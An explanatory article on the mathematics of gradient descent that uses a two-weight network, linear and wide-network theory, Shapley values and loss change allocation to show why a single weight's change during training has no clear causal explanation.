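# Why single weight changes in neural networks trained by gradient descent resist causal explanation

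## What a weight change is and what it would mean to explain one

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights (or parameters), which together determine what the network does with any input. A training procedure called gradient descent sets their values. It usually starts from random values and repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that should make the network's outputs less wrong. Even a small language model has hundreds of millions of weights, and each may move more than a hundred thousand times before training ends.

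Engineers can record every one of those movements, but there is rarely a useful answer to why a particular weight went from 0.031 to 0.029 at a particular step, or what good that did. Mathematics and experiments partly explain why, but the answer also depends on what one accepts as an explanation.

### Networks and training

A network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by the weight on that connection, then adds up the results. It usually then applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which is passed to the next layer. The activations of the last layer are the network's output, such as a price, a score for "this picture shows a cat" or, in a language model, a score for each fragment of text that might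 come next.

Training needs a measure of error. The loss is a single number that grows as the outputs depart from the right answers in the training data. For each weight one can then ask how the loss would respond if that weight alone moved by a tiny amount and all the others stayed put. The answer is a slope. A slope of −2 means that raising the weight slightly lowers the loss by about twice as much. The gradient is the list of all these slopes, one per weight, and an algorithm by the name of backpropagation computes the whole list in one backward pass through the layers. Then all the weights move at once, each by the same rule:

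new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small positive number that sets the size of the step, and the minus sign moves each weight downhill. Computing the slopes over the entire training set would take too long, so each step averages them over a mini-batch, a small random sample of examples. The next step uses another mini-batch and starts from the updated weights. Many current optimisers add running averages of past slopes to this rule, which gives them more to keep track of but leaves the calculation just as exact. A weight change is the difference between a weight's values at two points in this process, which may be one step or a whole run apart.

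Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, "Nothing about the learning process is hidden." People wrote the equations that govern training, so researchers don't have to infer them from observations, as an ecologist does for a population. Researchers can also record every weight, activation, slope and loss value along the way. In their view, the obstacle to a theory is complexity, because the many weights affect one another's movements.

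### A network with two weights

Most of the trouble already appears in a network with one neuron in the middle, no non-linear function and two weights in a row. The input x passes through w1 and then through w2:

output = w1 × w2 × x

loss = ½ × (target − output)²

The ½ is there only to cancel a 2 when one works out the slopes, which are:

slope for w1 = −(target − output) × w2 × x

slope for w2 = −(target − output) × w1 × x

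Suppose w1 is 1, w2 is 2, and the only training example has input 1 and target 3. The output is 2, the error is 1 and the loss is 0.5. The slopes are −2 for w1 and −1 for w2. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes w1 to 1.2 and w2 to 2.1. The output is now 2.52, and the loss has dropped to about 0.115.

The example comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, which studied a three-layer linear network with full weight matrices. They showed that for uncorrelated inputs, suitable starting weights and very small steps, training splits into separate two-number systems, each obeying the equations above. Each system corresponds to one pattern of correlation between inputs and outputs, and the product of its two numbers climbs towards the strength of that pattern, s. If both numbers start out equal and tiny, the product stays near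 zero for a long time, then rises quickly and levels off. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong patterns before weak ones. When Saxe and colleagues simulated a non-linear network on the same task, its learning curves looked similar, though they warned that the similarity probably depends on the problem.

So such a network computes a straight line, but its training is not simple, because the slope of the loss for each weight depends on the other weight. *Position* (2025) urges theorists to solve linear models of this kind before non-linear ones, and argues that these training dynamics are enough to explain several puzzles of large networks, including the emergence of new abilities in language models. However, the two-weight network can only multiply its input by a constant, and some of what happens in large networks has no counterpart in it.

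### Four questions about one change

Take the move of w1 from 1 to 1.2. "Why did it change?" can mean at least four things, which are easy to run together:

1. The arithmetic question: which calculation produced the change?
2. The history question: which training examples, and which earlier steps, led to it?
3. The effect question: what did the change do to the loss, or to the network's behaviour?
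4. The job question: what does the weight do in the network now, at its new value?

The arithmetic question has a complete answer. The change of 0.2 is the learning rate (0.1) times the error (1) times w2 (2) times the input (1). In a network with billions of weights, the expression for a slope is much longer, but backpropagation still evaluates it. Anyone who has the weights from before the step, the mini-batch and the training settings can repeat the calculation.

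Having all of those takes some forethought. The data are the easier part. *Pythia* (2023), a suite of open language models for research, came with a script that reproduces the exact order of the training data, so researchers can read the contents of the batch at each step. Weights take up far more room. *PolyPythias* (2025), which extends the suite to ten runs per model size, provides 154 snapshots of each run: one before training, ten at steps 1 to 512 with the gaps doubling, and one every thousand steps up to step 143,000. For one run of the largest model in that set, with 410 million weights, saving a snapshot after every step would take about 235 terabytes at four bytes per weight. The 154 snapshots take about 250 gigabytes.

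One can recover the missing steps by rerunning training from the nearest snapshot, but only if the rerun produces the same numbers, and by default it often does not. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and graphics processors do not always add in the same order. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a comparison of two ways to adapt a language model, reports that its training runs did not repeat bit for bit even with the same random seed, the number that fixes the random choices. The software's deterministic mode fixed this with no penalty at that scale, but from the first steps the weights followed a different path than they had without it, so switching the mode on afterwards will not recover an earlier run.

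With the right preparation, exact replay also works on large models. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run built for auditors. Its arithmetic gives identical bits on every repetition and its training data comes in one fixed stream, so an auditor with a single device can replay a step that a cluster of machines performed. *ReplayAudit* (2026) tested replay on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. All 2,100 steps tested, on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, matched bit for bit, and determinism slowed each step by about 9 to 13 percent. The arithmetic question therefore always has an answer, and people who plan for it can retrieve that answer years later.

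### Explanation by intervention

How much the answer is worth depends on what an explanation should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes a widespread view in the philosophy of science that ties explanation to intervention. On this view, one thing causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second, or at least its probability. The intervention must affect the second only through the first. Explaining an outcome then means showing how it would have been different if its causes had been different. Birth-control pills don't explain why a man who takes them doesn't get pregnant, because he wouldn't get pregnant without them either.

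Claims of this kind also hold only within a range. The rule that a spring's force grows in proportion to its stretch describes a causal relationship for moderate pulls, but it fails when someone pulls hard enough to break the spring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a rule that holds under a wider range of interventions generally lets one answer more questions about what would have happened otherwise.

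Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, has adopted much of this standard. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field by the explanations it seeks, which must, among other things, be falsifiable and identify the causal processes behind a phenomenon, not just correlations. Neural networks are unusually convenient for such work because researchers can intervene on a weight by overwriting a number and running the program again.

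A slope is itself a small explanation by intervention, but it is accurate only for very small changes. The slope of −2 for w1 implies that raising w1 by 0.2, with w2 held at 2, should lower the loss by 0.4, but the loss actually falls by 0.32. Raising w1 by 1 does not lower the loss at all, because the output becomes 4, which overshoots the target by as much as it fell short before. The update rule also supports claims about what would have been different. If the error had been 2, for example, w1 would have moved by 0.4. But the rule takes the current value of w2 as given and does not explain how earlier training produced it.

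Answering the other three questions requires interventions that the log of a run does not contain. The history question requires knowing what value w1 would have had if some example had been missing or had come later. This is easy to compute for a single step, but over a whole run, removing one example can change the weights that every later step starts from, so the only strict test is to train the network again.

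For the effect question, we have to imagine a case in which w1 stays at 1. The log shows a single fall in loss and two weights that moved together. How much of the fall is due to w1 depends on whether w2 still moves in the imagined case, and the log contains no basis for choosing. In a long run, we also have to decide whether to measure the loss immediately after undoing the change or let training continue first.

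The job question is hard to answer for a single weight, though it looks simpler because one can overwrite the finished weight and observe the output. In the two-weight network, setting either w1 or w2 to zero makes the output zero for every input. After the one step above, the network multiplies its input by 2.52, the product of the weights 1.2 and 2.1. One cannot assign any part of this job to the 1.2 without mentioning the 2.1.

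In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, an essay for lay readers, Gyges puts the limit of present understanding in much the same place. People understand the mathematics, the training method and the training objective, because someone had to write them as code. Gradient descent is a kind of search for a solution to a problem we set. We know the problem and that the search found some solution, but we mostly do not know what that solution is.

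### Two kinds of opacity

Philosophers of science have named two of these gaps. A network is training-opaque when experts cannot say, on inspection, how in general its weights resulted from its training data. It is inference-opaque when experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. Philosophers of science have also drawn a parallel distinction between opacity about how a network learns and opacity about what it has learned, holding that the second does not reduce to the first.

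Training-opacity concerns the history question, asked of the whole network, and inference-opacity concerns something close to the job question. Either can occur alone. It is easy to see what a two-weight network computes, but its weights may be impossible to trace back to the data if nobody recorded the order of the training examples. Conversely, a classifier that consists of millions of simple frequencies counted directly from the data is easy to trace to its source, but it has too many frequencies for a person to follow how they combine to produce a classification.

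Both definitions depend on what an expert can tell by inspecting a network. An experimenter can also overwrite a weight, or retrain the network without a particular example, and may learn things that inspection could not reveal. A network can therefore be opaque in both senses and still be explainable, if the experiments are practical to run and their results do not depend too heavily on what else the experimenter holds fixed.

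## How each weight's change depends on all the others

In the two-weight network, the formula for each weight's slope includes the other weight. Slopes depend on other weights in networks of any size, because backpropagation computes every slope from numbers that the other weights help determine.

### Forward pass and backward pass

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described backpropagation as two passes through the network. The forward pass computes and stores every neuron's activation, layer by layer. The backward pass works from the output towards the input:

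1. For each output neuron, find how the loss would respond to a tiny rise in its activation. With the squared error of the two-weight network, this is the output minus the target.
2. Multiply the result by the slope of the neuron's non-linear function at its current input. The product is the neuron's error signal, the response of the loss to a tiny rise in the sum that enters the neuron.
3. Multiply the error signal by the activation that arrives over each incoming connection. This gives the slope for the weight on that connection.
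4. For each neuron one layer further back, multiply the weight on every outgoing connection by the error signal at its far end, and add up the products. The total is the response of the loss to that neuron's activation, and the procedure returns to step 2.

A weight's slope is therefore a product of two numbers:

slope = incoming activation × error signal of the receiving neuron

Weights in earlier layers determine the incoming activation, and the error signal comes back through the weights in later layers. Weights in the same layer matter too, because they affect the output and therefore the size of the error. Other weights can also make a neuron's slope zero. If the neuron replaces negative sums with zero and its current sum is negative, its function is flat at that point, so its error signal is zero and that example has no effect on its incoming weights.

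The two-weight network shows how strong the dependence can be. Let the input be 1, the target 1, w1 0.5 and the learning rate 0.2, and vary only w2:

| w2 | Output | Error (target − output) | Change in w1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

The same weight, starting at the same value and trained on the same example, can rise, stay the same or fall. In the first and last rows, w1 falls by 0.3 for opposite reasons, which a log of w1 alone would not distinguish. When w2 is 3, the output is too high, and lowering w1 brings it down. When w2 is −1, the output is too low, and lowering w1 raises it because w2 reverses the sign.

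### Credit for a million decisions

The general difficulty is older than backpropagation. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) considered machines that learn from success and failure, and pointed out that a game of chess yields a single result after perhaps a million internal decisions. Minsky called the task of dividing credit for the result among these decisions the credit-assignment problem. Giving each decision a millionth of the credit works only if the decisions are nearly independent, and Minsky thought machines whose decisions were that independent were weak problem-solvers.

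Minsky's cautionary example was a program by Friedberg that tried to learn to write 64-instruction programs for a simple simulated computer. Whenever a program succeeded, the method made each of its instructions more likely to appear in the same place again. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance. Minsky argued that one can credit a working program only to functional groups of instructions, such as subroutines, and that rewarding single instructions was therefore unlikely to work.

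Backpropagation solves a large part of this problem for networks. It calculates a slope for each weight, which gives the direction to move that weight. But the slopes do not show what effect each move had, because each slope is calculated with the other weights held fixed, and then all the weights move together.

In the last row of the table, both weights move exactly as their slopes dictate, w1 from 0.5 to 0.2 and w2 from 3 to 2.95. Together the two moves cut the loss from 0.125 to 0.084, but moving w1 alone would have cut it to 0.080. The move of w2 therefore lowers the loss by 0.012 if w1 stays put, but raises it by 0.004 if w1 moves as well. This happens because moving w1 alone already takes the output from 1.5 down to 0.6, well past the target, and lowering w2 takes it further still. The separate reductions add up to 0.057, while the actual reduction is 0.041. The 0.016 difference is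 the interaction between the two moves.

Minsky's point about functional groups has a close parallel in a network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained to detect whether six binary inputs are mirror-symmetric. One of its two hidden neurons (neurons between input and output) has a weight of 14.2 from the first input and −14.2 from the last, so their contributions cancel when those inputs match. The other two pairs work the same way. The sizes of the three pairs are roughly in the ratio 1:2:4, so only a symmetric pattern cancels completely. The weight of 14.2 is useful because its partner is −14.2, and it would be a poor value if its partner were, say, −5.

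### What the optimiser adds

The table shows one step on one example under the simplest update rule. In real training, several other factors also affect how an example changes a weight.

The first is averaging over the mini-batch. Suppose we add a second example, with the same input but a target of −1, to the row where w2 is 1. The slope for w1 is −0.5 on the first example and 1.5 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and w1 falls by 0.1. The first example alone would have raised w1 by 0.1.

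Momentum adds part of a weight's previous change to its next one. Rumelhart and colleagues already used it, typically keeping 90 percent of the previous change. If w2 is 2 and w1 has just risen by 0.1, then w1 rises by another 0.09 even though the output is exactly right. At that rate, a slope from ten steps ago still contributes at about 35 percent of its original strength.

*The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Kakade and colleagues, 2025) describes Adam as the most widely used optimiser for large language models. Adam also rescales each change, dividing a running average of the weight's slope by the square root of a running average of the squared slope. A weight whose slope stays at −0.5 therefore moves as far per step as one whose slope stays at −0.005, so the size of a change is weak evidence of how much the loss depended on that weight. Muon, a newer optimiser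 that engineers have used on a language model with 16 billion weights, operates on whole weight matrices. It adjusts the matrix of averaged slopes so that its independent directions all have about the same strength. Each weight's change therefore depends on the slopes of all the others in its matrix, in addition to the dependence that backpropagation already creates.

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, whatever the examples are. Rumelhart and colleagues used 0.2 percent in a network that learned family relationships. They noted that after long training the decay balances the slope of the error, so a weight's final size indicates how useful it is for reducing the error. The slope measures this usefulness for a tiny change in the weight with all the other weights at their final values, so even this near-explanation of a single weight depends on the others.

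A weight often moves in a direction that raises the loss. In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) divided the change in loss among the individual weights of small image classifiers. They found that, averaged over training, only 50 to 58 percent of the weights that had any effect on the loss in a given step lowered it. They name noisy mini-batches, momentum and overly large steps as possible causes.

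### Interactions between pairs of weights

A second derivative measures how a slope changes as a weight moves. For a pair of weights, it gives the change in one weight's slope per unit of movement in the other. In the two-weight network with input and target both 1, this pair term is

2 × w1 × w2 − 1

When w1 is 0.5 and w2 is 1, the pair term is 0, so at that point small changes in w2 do not affect the slope for w1. If w2 is 3 instead, the pair term is 2. The interaction depends on the current values of the weights, so a single measurement of it cannot be reused for the rest of training.

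Pair terms also only approximate the interaction for steps of ordinary size. Multiplying the pair term by the two changes from the last row of the table gives a predicted interaction of 2 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.03, nearly twice the actual 0.016. The difference comes from terms with higher powers of the changes. In a chain of ten weights, some terms involve all ten at once.

A network with n weights has n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs of weights, or about n²/2. A language model with 150 million weights, which is small by current standards, has about 11 quadrillion pairs. Storing one number for each pair would take around 45 petabytes, and the numbers change after every training step.

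Abreu and colleagues measured how much this information would help training. They used the Gauss-Newton matrix, which approximates the full table of second derivatives by including the curvature of the loss but treating the network's outputs as linear in its weights. The matrix was too large to compute, so they approximated each training step based on it by running an ordinary optimiser on a simplified version of the model. On a model with 150 million weights, this method reached a target loss in 54 steps, compared with 292 for SOAP, the best existing optimiser they tested. A version that ignored all pairs of weights in different layers needed 78 steps.

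Interactions therefore carry a good deal of information about how to change the weights, and most of the useful part seems to be within layers. But the advantage appeared only with very large batches. With batches of up to 4 million tokens (fragments of text), SOAP did about as well as the full method. The result also doesn't show that interactions across layers are small. The version without them needed the option of smaller steps to stay stable, as one would expect if layers that each take a good step can overshoot together, like w1 and w2 above.

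### Linear networks: patterns across whole matrices

Interactions do not always rule out an exact solution. For the two-weight network with very small steps, Saxe and colleagues showed that w1² − w2² stays constant throughout training. Since the product of the weights must end at the target, their starting values determine their final values. With a target of 1 and w1 starting at 0.5, w1 ends at about 0.83 if w2 starts at 1, 0.50 if it starts at 2, and 0.34 if it starts at 3. This is a causal explanation of a single weight's final value, and it holds under a wide range of interventions, but it has to include the other weight's starting value.

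To solve larger linear networks, Saxe and colleagues stopped following individual weights and used a standard operation, singular value decomposition, to find the separately growing patterns described earlier. Each pattern links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. The patterns generally extend over the whole weight matrix, so a single weight is a sum of contributions from all of them.

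A weight that sums the contributions of several patterns can rise and then fall even though every pattern only grows. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons. A strong pattern (strength 4) depends on the sum of the inputs, and a weak one (strength 1) depends on their difference. With suitable initial weights, the weight from the second input to the first hidden neuron equals half the size of the strong pattern minus half the size of the weak one. The strong pattern grows first, to a size of 2, and raises the weight to about 1. Then the weak pattern grows to a size of 1 and lowers the weight to 0.5. The only event behind this reversal is that the network learned the weaker pattern, which involved all four weights in the matrix.

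Different starting weights can place the strong pattern entirely in the first hidden neuron. The same weight then rises to about 1.41 and stays there, while the network as a whole learns exactly the same function at the same pace. The data explain how the patterns grow, but a single weight's path also depends on how the random starting weights spread the patterns across the neurons.

Unless the initial weights are suitable, the patterns compete for the same hidden neurons, and the equations become hard to solve exactly. In simulations that started from small random weights, the solution was still a good approximation. According to *Neural networks* (2023), a review, deep linear networks also reproduce several features of how children learn concepts, including how they gradually split broad categories into finer ones. Because these networks compute only linear functions, however, *Make Haste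 Slowly* (2025) treats them as a model of how depth in particular affects learning.

### Very wide networks: small changes that add up

The second solvable case removes most of the interactions. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, studied networks with very many neurons per layer. They proved that, as the width grows and the learning rate stays below a threshold, training approaches that of a simplified model whose output is linear in the weight changes:

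new output = initial output + sum over all weights of (sensitivity × change)

Unlike deep linear networks, which are linear in their inputs but not in their weights, very wide networks are nearly linear in their weights but not in their inputs. The sensitivity of their output to each weight therefore stays practically constant at its value before training.

Linearity is possible because each weight hardly moves. Suppose the output is the sum of a million weights divided by a thousand, and each weight starts with a size of about 1. If every weight rises by 0.001, the output rises by 1. So the function changes a great deal while each weight changes by about a tenth of a percent. Lee and colleagues checked this by training networks of different widths on 128 images of handwritten digits. After about 131,000 steps, the relative change in the weights was proportional to one over the square root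 of the width in the first and last layers, and to one over the width in the middle layers. Researchers call training with such small relative changes the lazy regime.

For squared error, a formula gives each weight's change without a training run. The change is a sum over the training examples, where each example contributes the initial sensitivity of its output to that weight, multiplied by a coefficient that is the same for all weights. We can therefore use the formula to explain why any weight moved, and the weight's effect on the output is the output's sensitivity to it times its change, whatever the other weights do.

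Single-weight explanations should work best in this setting, and in a sense they do work, but they are not very informative. The explanation of the function is a list of a million or more tiny contributions, and the coefficients in the formula depend on all the examples and all the weights together. The effects of the weight changes on the output add up, but their effects on the loss still depend on how the other weights have changed. Suppose the loss is half the squared error, the output is 1 too low, and each of the million changes above adds a millionth. The first change on its own lowers the loss by about a millionth. Undoing one change at the end raises the loss by only half a trillionth, because the other changes have already removed almost all of the error.

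*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) gives another reason to look beyond single units. It argues that features, if defined through statistical relationships between data points, develop during training even in the limit of infinite width. In that limit, the activations of individual neurons stay at their initial values, so looking only at them can suggest that the network learns no features.

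### How far real networks depart from both cases

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that lazy training depends more on the scale of a model's output than on the model's width. If the output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large factor, the weights need to move only a little to produce the right answers, and almost any model becomes lazy. They used this to make standard image classifiers lazy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A widened VGG-11 network classified 89.7 percent of the test images correctly with normal training and 61.7 percent with lazy training. For a ResNet, another common design, the figures were 91.0 and 56.7 percent.

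Part of this gap comes from the optimisation. The lazy networks classified only 61.0 and 55.0 percent of their training images correctly, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a linear problem that gradient descent solves very slowly. They also cite a specially designed linear version of a network that reached 77.4 percent, but still conclude that wide networks which perform well are far from the lazy limit.

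Lee and colleagues knew of this argument and reported that the linear model matched the training of several practical designs very closely, including a wide residual network. The two results are compatible because a network of realistic size can be trained so that the linear theory predicts it well, but networks trained for accuracy usually fall outside the conditions where it does. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) likewise describes practical networks as often far from the lazy limit, in the rich or feature-learning regime, where the internal representations adapt to the task. The sensitivities then change during training, and the sum no longer holds.

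*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a continuum between the two regimes, where a network's position depends on the scale of its initial weights, both overall and from layer to layer. A network can also move along this continuum during training. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later handles new ones correctly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that some theories explain this as a delayed switch from lazy to rich learning. One network may also be in both regimes at once, since *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) suggests that it may be more natural to apply the distinction to each pattern in a weight matrix than to the whole model.

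The exact solution for linear networks also assumes steps so small that the weights follow a smooth path. But *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) explains that much of real training takes place at the edge of stability, where no such path describes it. If the loss has curvature c along some direction, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum along that direction by 1 − η × c. Once c exceeds 2/η, each step lands further from the minimum, on the opposite side. Training tends to hover around this threshold, and the weights swing back and forth across the minimum while the loss falls over the longer run.

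The path's average over time is easier to analyse than the exact path. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) derives an equation for this average, called the central flow. The loss falls steadily along the central flow, which closely matches experiments on many datasets and architectures. A single recorded change in a weight, however, may be mostly a swing that the next step reverses.

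## Dividing an improvement among the weights

Because the weights' movements depend on one another, explaining each one separately may be too much to expect. A more modest goal is to divide the improvement among the weights. The loss fell by a known amount while every weight moved by a known amount, so perhaps we can assign each weight a share of the fall. Such a division would seem to answer the effect question.

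### Two weights and one fall in loss

If the earlier two-weight network has input 1 and target 1, and training moves both weights from 0.2 to 1, the output rises from 0.04 to 1 and the loss falls from 0.4608 to zero.

Two obvious measures of w1's contribution disagree. Changing only w1 from its initial to its final value lowers the loss by 0.1408, while returning only w1 to its initial value after training raises the loss by 0.32. The numbers for w2 are the same, because the two weights play the same part in the network. The first measure therefore credits the two weights with a total of 0.2816, which is 0.1792 less than the actual improvement of 0.4608. The second credits them with 0.64, which is 0.1792 too much. This difference is the interaction between the two changes, which the first measure leaves out and the second counts twice.

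The shares will add up correctly if we move the weights one at a time and credit each with the fall in loss that occurs as it moves. But then the order matters:

| Order | Share of w1 | Share of w2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 first | 0.1408 | 0.3200 | 0.4608 |
| w2 first | 0.3200 | 0.1408 | 0.4608 |
| Average of both orders | 0.2304 | 0.2304 | 0.4608 |

Whichever weight is changed second gets more than twice as much credit, even though the two changes are identical. The training log contains no order to use, because the weights changed at the same time during training.

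The last row uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings. It averages each member's contribution over all the orders in which members could join, so interchangeable members get equal shares. This is a reasonable way to divide money, but it is less useful as an explanation, because neither moving w1 alone nor putting it back changes the loss by 0.2304.

An exact Shapley value also requires the loss for every combination of moved and unmoved weights. For a network with 84,060 weights, the number of combinations has 25,305 digits. One can estimate the value by averaging over a random sample of orders, but nearly all the networks evaluated would be mixtures of initial and final weights that never existed during training.

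Biologists face the same difficulty when they ask how much of a trait is due to an organism's genes and how much to its environment. Lewontin (1974), in *Annotation*, compared the question to building a wall. If two men lay bricks, we can count the bricks each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, there is no sensible way to measure their relative contributions. Lewontin concluded that we can assign quantities to the causes of a single event only if those causes are completely independent. By that standard, any division of the 0.4608 is partly a convention and should be judged by its usefulness.

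### Loss change allocation

Lan and colleagues avoid choosing an order by following the path that training actually took. Their method, loss change allocation (LCA), cuts the path into tiny moves. For each tiny move, it multiplies every weight's slope by that weight's movement, and the products add up to the change in loss. The interactions drop out because they depend on the product of two movements, which becomes negligible when both are tiny. A weight's share is the sum of its products along the whole path:

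share of weight i = ∫ (slope for weight i) d(weight i)

The shares are in the same units as the loss and add up to its total change. A negative share means the weight's movements lowered the loss on balance.

Every path between the same two points gives the same total, but the weights' shares depend on the path. If w1 moves first and then w2, the method reproduces the first row of the table. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps two equal weights equal, so it follows the diagonal, where each weight's share is a fall of 0.2304. This equals the Shapley value because the example is symmetric. In the previous section's step, which took w1 from 0.5 to 0.2 and w2 from 3 to 2.95, w2's share along the straight path is a fall of 0.0019, but its Shapley value is 0.0041.

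Between any two paths with the same ends, w1's share differs by the integral of the pair term from the previous section over the area between the paths. For the two paths with corners, the difference is 0.1792, which equals the interaction. The actual path therefore gives one division of the interaction, but another path would divide it differently.

Real training steps are not tiny, so a weight's slope changes in the course of a step. LCA corrects for this with Simpson's rule, which replaces the initial slope by a weighted average:

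average slope = (slope at start + 4 × slope at midpoint + slope at end) / 6

share for one step = average slope × change in the weight

Suppose one large step takes both weights from 0.2 to 1. The slope for each weight is −0.192 at the start, −0.384 halfway and 0 at the end. The initial slope alone would give each weight a share of −0.1536. The weighted average of the three slopes is −0.288, and multiplying it by the movement of 0.8 gives the exact share, −0.2304.

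In real networks, the initial slope usually overstates the fall in loss instead, because the loss tends to curve upwards. Across nine combinations of network and optimiser, Lan and colleagues found that initial slopes overstated the total fall by between 75 and about 4,250 percent. With Simpson's rule, the error was at most 0.27 percent. Where one midpoint was not enough, they divided the step further until its error was below 0.001, and kept the total error under 1 percent.

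LCA aims to measure progress on all the training data, so it computes slopes over the whole training set rather than over the mini-batch whose slopes moved the weights. This is slow. For a ResNet with 273,066 weights, computing the slopes for a single step took 18 to 20 seconds on one graphics processor. *LCA* presented the method as a general tool for studying training. A few months earlier, *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2019) had already used a similar sum for each weight to find where a network loses its ability to do an earlier task.

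### What the shares look like

Lan and colleagues applied LCA to two networks that classify handwritten digits and two that classify the CIFAR-10 photographs, a ResNet and a design called AllCNN. The networks had between 84,060 and about 1.4 million weights. In an average step, only 50 to 58 percent of the weights lowered the loss. Over the course of training, most individual weights lowered the loss in about half of the steps and raised it in the other half, so most were neither consistently good nor consistently bad.

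This is largely because weights swing back and forth. In the ResNet, when its optimiser was gradient descent with momentum, a weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average, and its slope changed sign every 9.5 steps. Lan and colleagues plotted two weights from the last layer over 150 steps. Each lowered the loss as it moved towards the bottom of a valley, then raised it again as momentum carried it up the other side. Over the whole period, one had lowered the loss more than any other weight in the layer, with a share of −0.0030, and the other had raised it the most, with a share of +0.0034, even though both had moved in much the same way. A single weight's share is what remains after many gains and losses have cancelled, so it is hard to infer much from its sign.

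The shares were also very uneven. Most were close to zero, but extreme values contributed about three times as much as they would in a normal distribution. Examining one weight picked at random therefore gives little information about where most of the change in loss came from.

Weights that feed into the same neuron, or come from the same one, behaved more regularly, tending to lower and raise the loss at the same times. For each layer of the smaller digit network, Lan and colleagues listed the 20 steps in which that layer lowered the loss most, and 12 steps appeared on all three lists.

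### Layers that raise the loss

Adding up the shares of all the weights in a layer removes much of the noise. Lan and colleagues did this for the ResNet and found that, over the whole of training, its first and last layers raised the loss while all the other layers lowered it. The finding for the first and last layers held up statistically over ten runs. It suggests that the network might learn better if those two layers stayed still. One can test this by freezing a layer, which means leaving its weights at their random initial values while the rest of the network trains.

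Freezing the first layer removed its harmful share but did not improve the final loss. The other layers, especially the nearest ones, now lowered the loss by less than before. The first layer had helped for the first few hundred steps and done harm after that, but freezing it at its best point brought no improvement either.

Freezing the last layer did lower the final training loss and the test loss. Its neighbours again contributed less, but this time not by enough to cancel the gain. In AllCNN, the last layer also had a harmful share, but freezing it made the final loss worse.

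So three layers had shares of the same sign, but freezing one did not help, freezing another helped, and freezing the third hurt. All three shares were accurate. Each measures what a layer's movement did given how the other layers moved in that run, and freezing a layer changes how the others move.

Lan and colleagues suspected that the ResNet's last layer had a harmful share because its oscillations lagged behind those of the other layers. With momentum at 0.9, an update relies on slopes that are nine steps old on average. As they lowered the momentum for the last layer only, reducing its delay from nine steps to zero, its share went from harmful to strongly helpful, almost in proportion to the delay. The neighbouring layers eventually began to raise the loss instead.

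The two-weight network shows how timing alone can have this effect. Let both weights swing between 0.9 and 1.1, with w1 always moving first:

| Move | Output | Change in loss | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 rises | 0.81 → 0.99 | −0.018 | w1 |
| w2 rises | 0.99 → 1.21 | +0.022 | w2 |
| w1 falls | 1.21 → 0.99 | −0.022 | w1 |
| w2 falls | 0.99 → 0.81 | +0.018 | w2 |

After one round, both weights and the loss are back where they started, but w1 has a share of −0.04 and w2 a share of +0.04. Ten rounds would multiply these shares by ten. If w2 moved first, the shares would be swapped. A layer can therefore build up a large harmful share without ending at bad values.

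### From a share to a cause

To treat a weight's share of the improvement as a cause, we have to know what would have happened without the weight's change. We can check this in the first example, where both weights go from 0.2 to 1. Resetting w1 to 0.2 after training raises the loss by 0.32. But if we hold w1 at 0.2 from the beginning and train only w2, then w2 climbs to 5, the output reaches 1, and the loss still falls to zero, so in the long run the change in w1 made no difference to the loss.

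The change in w1 did speed up training. With a learning rate of 0.1, normal training brings the output within 0.01 of the target in 38 steps, while training with w1 frozen takes 1,139. If both runs stop after 38 steps, freezing w1 reduces the improvement by 0.34. The contribution of the same weight change is therefore 0.23 if one follows the path, 0.32 if one undoes the change at the end, 0.34 if one freezes the weight and trains for a short time, and practically nothing if one freezes it and trains for a long time. The first figure comes from the record of one run, while the others require resetting or freezing the weight. When a network has spare parts that can take over a weight's role, the gap between the weight's share of the improvement and the effect of freezing it can be even larger.

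Dividing an improvement more exactly does not make the division a causal explanation. In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025) extended the path integral to AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and divided a network's predictions among its weights, training examples and training steps at once. The division is exact in theory, and in tests on three small networks it reproduced all of their classifications. But the researchers state that the method is not designed to provide causal explanations.

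The shares gave some information about the effects of removing weights. One experiment on a small image classifier kept the weights with the largest shares and set the rest to zero, except in the output layer. With 70 to 99 percent of the weights removed, accuracy was about as good as with an established pruning method that retrains the network after each round of deletions. This suggests that the finished network can often do without the weights that have small shares, but it doesn't show what the network would have learned if those weights had never moved.

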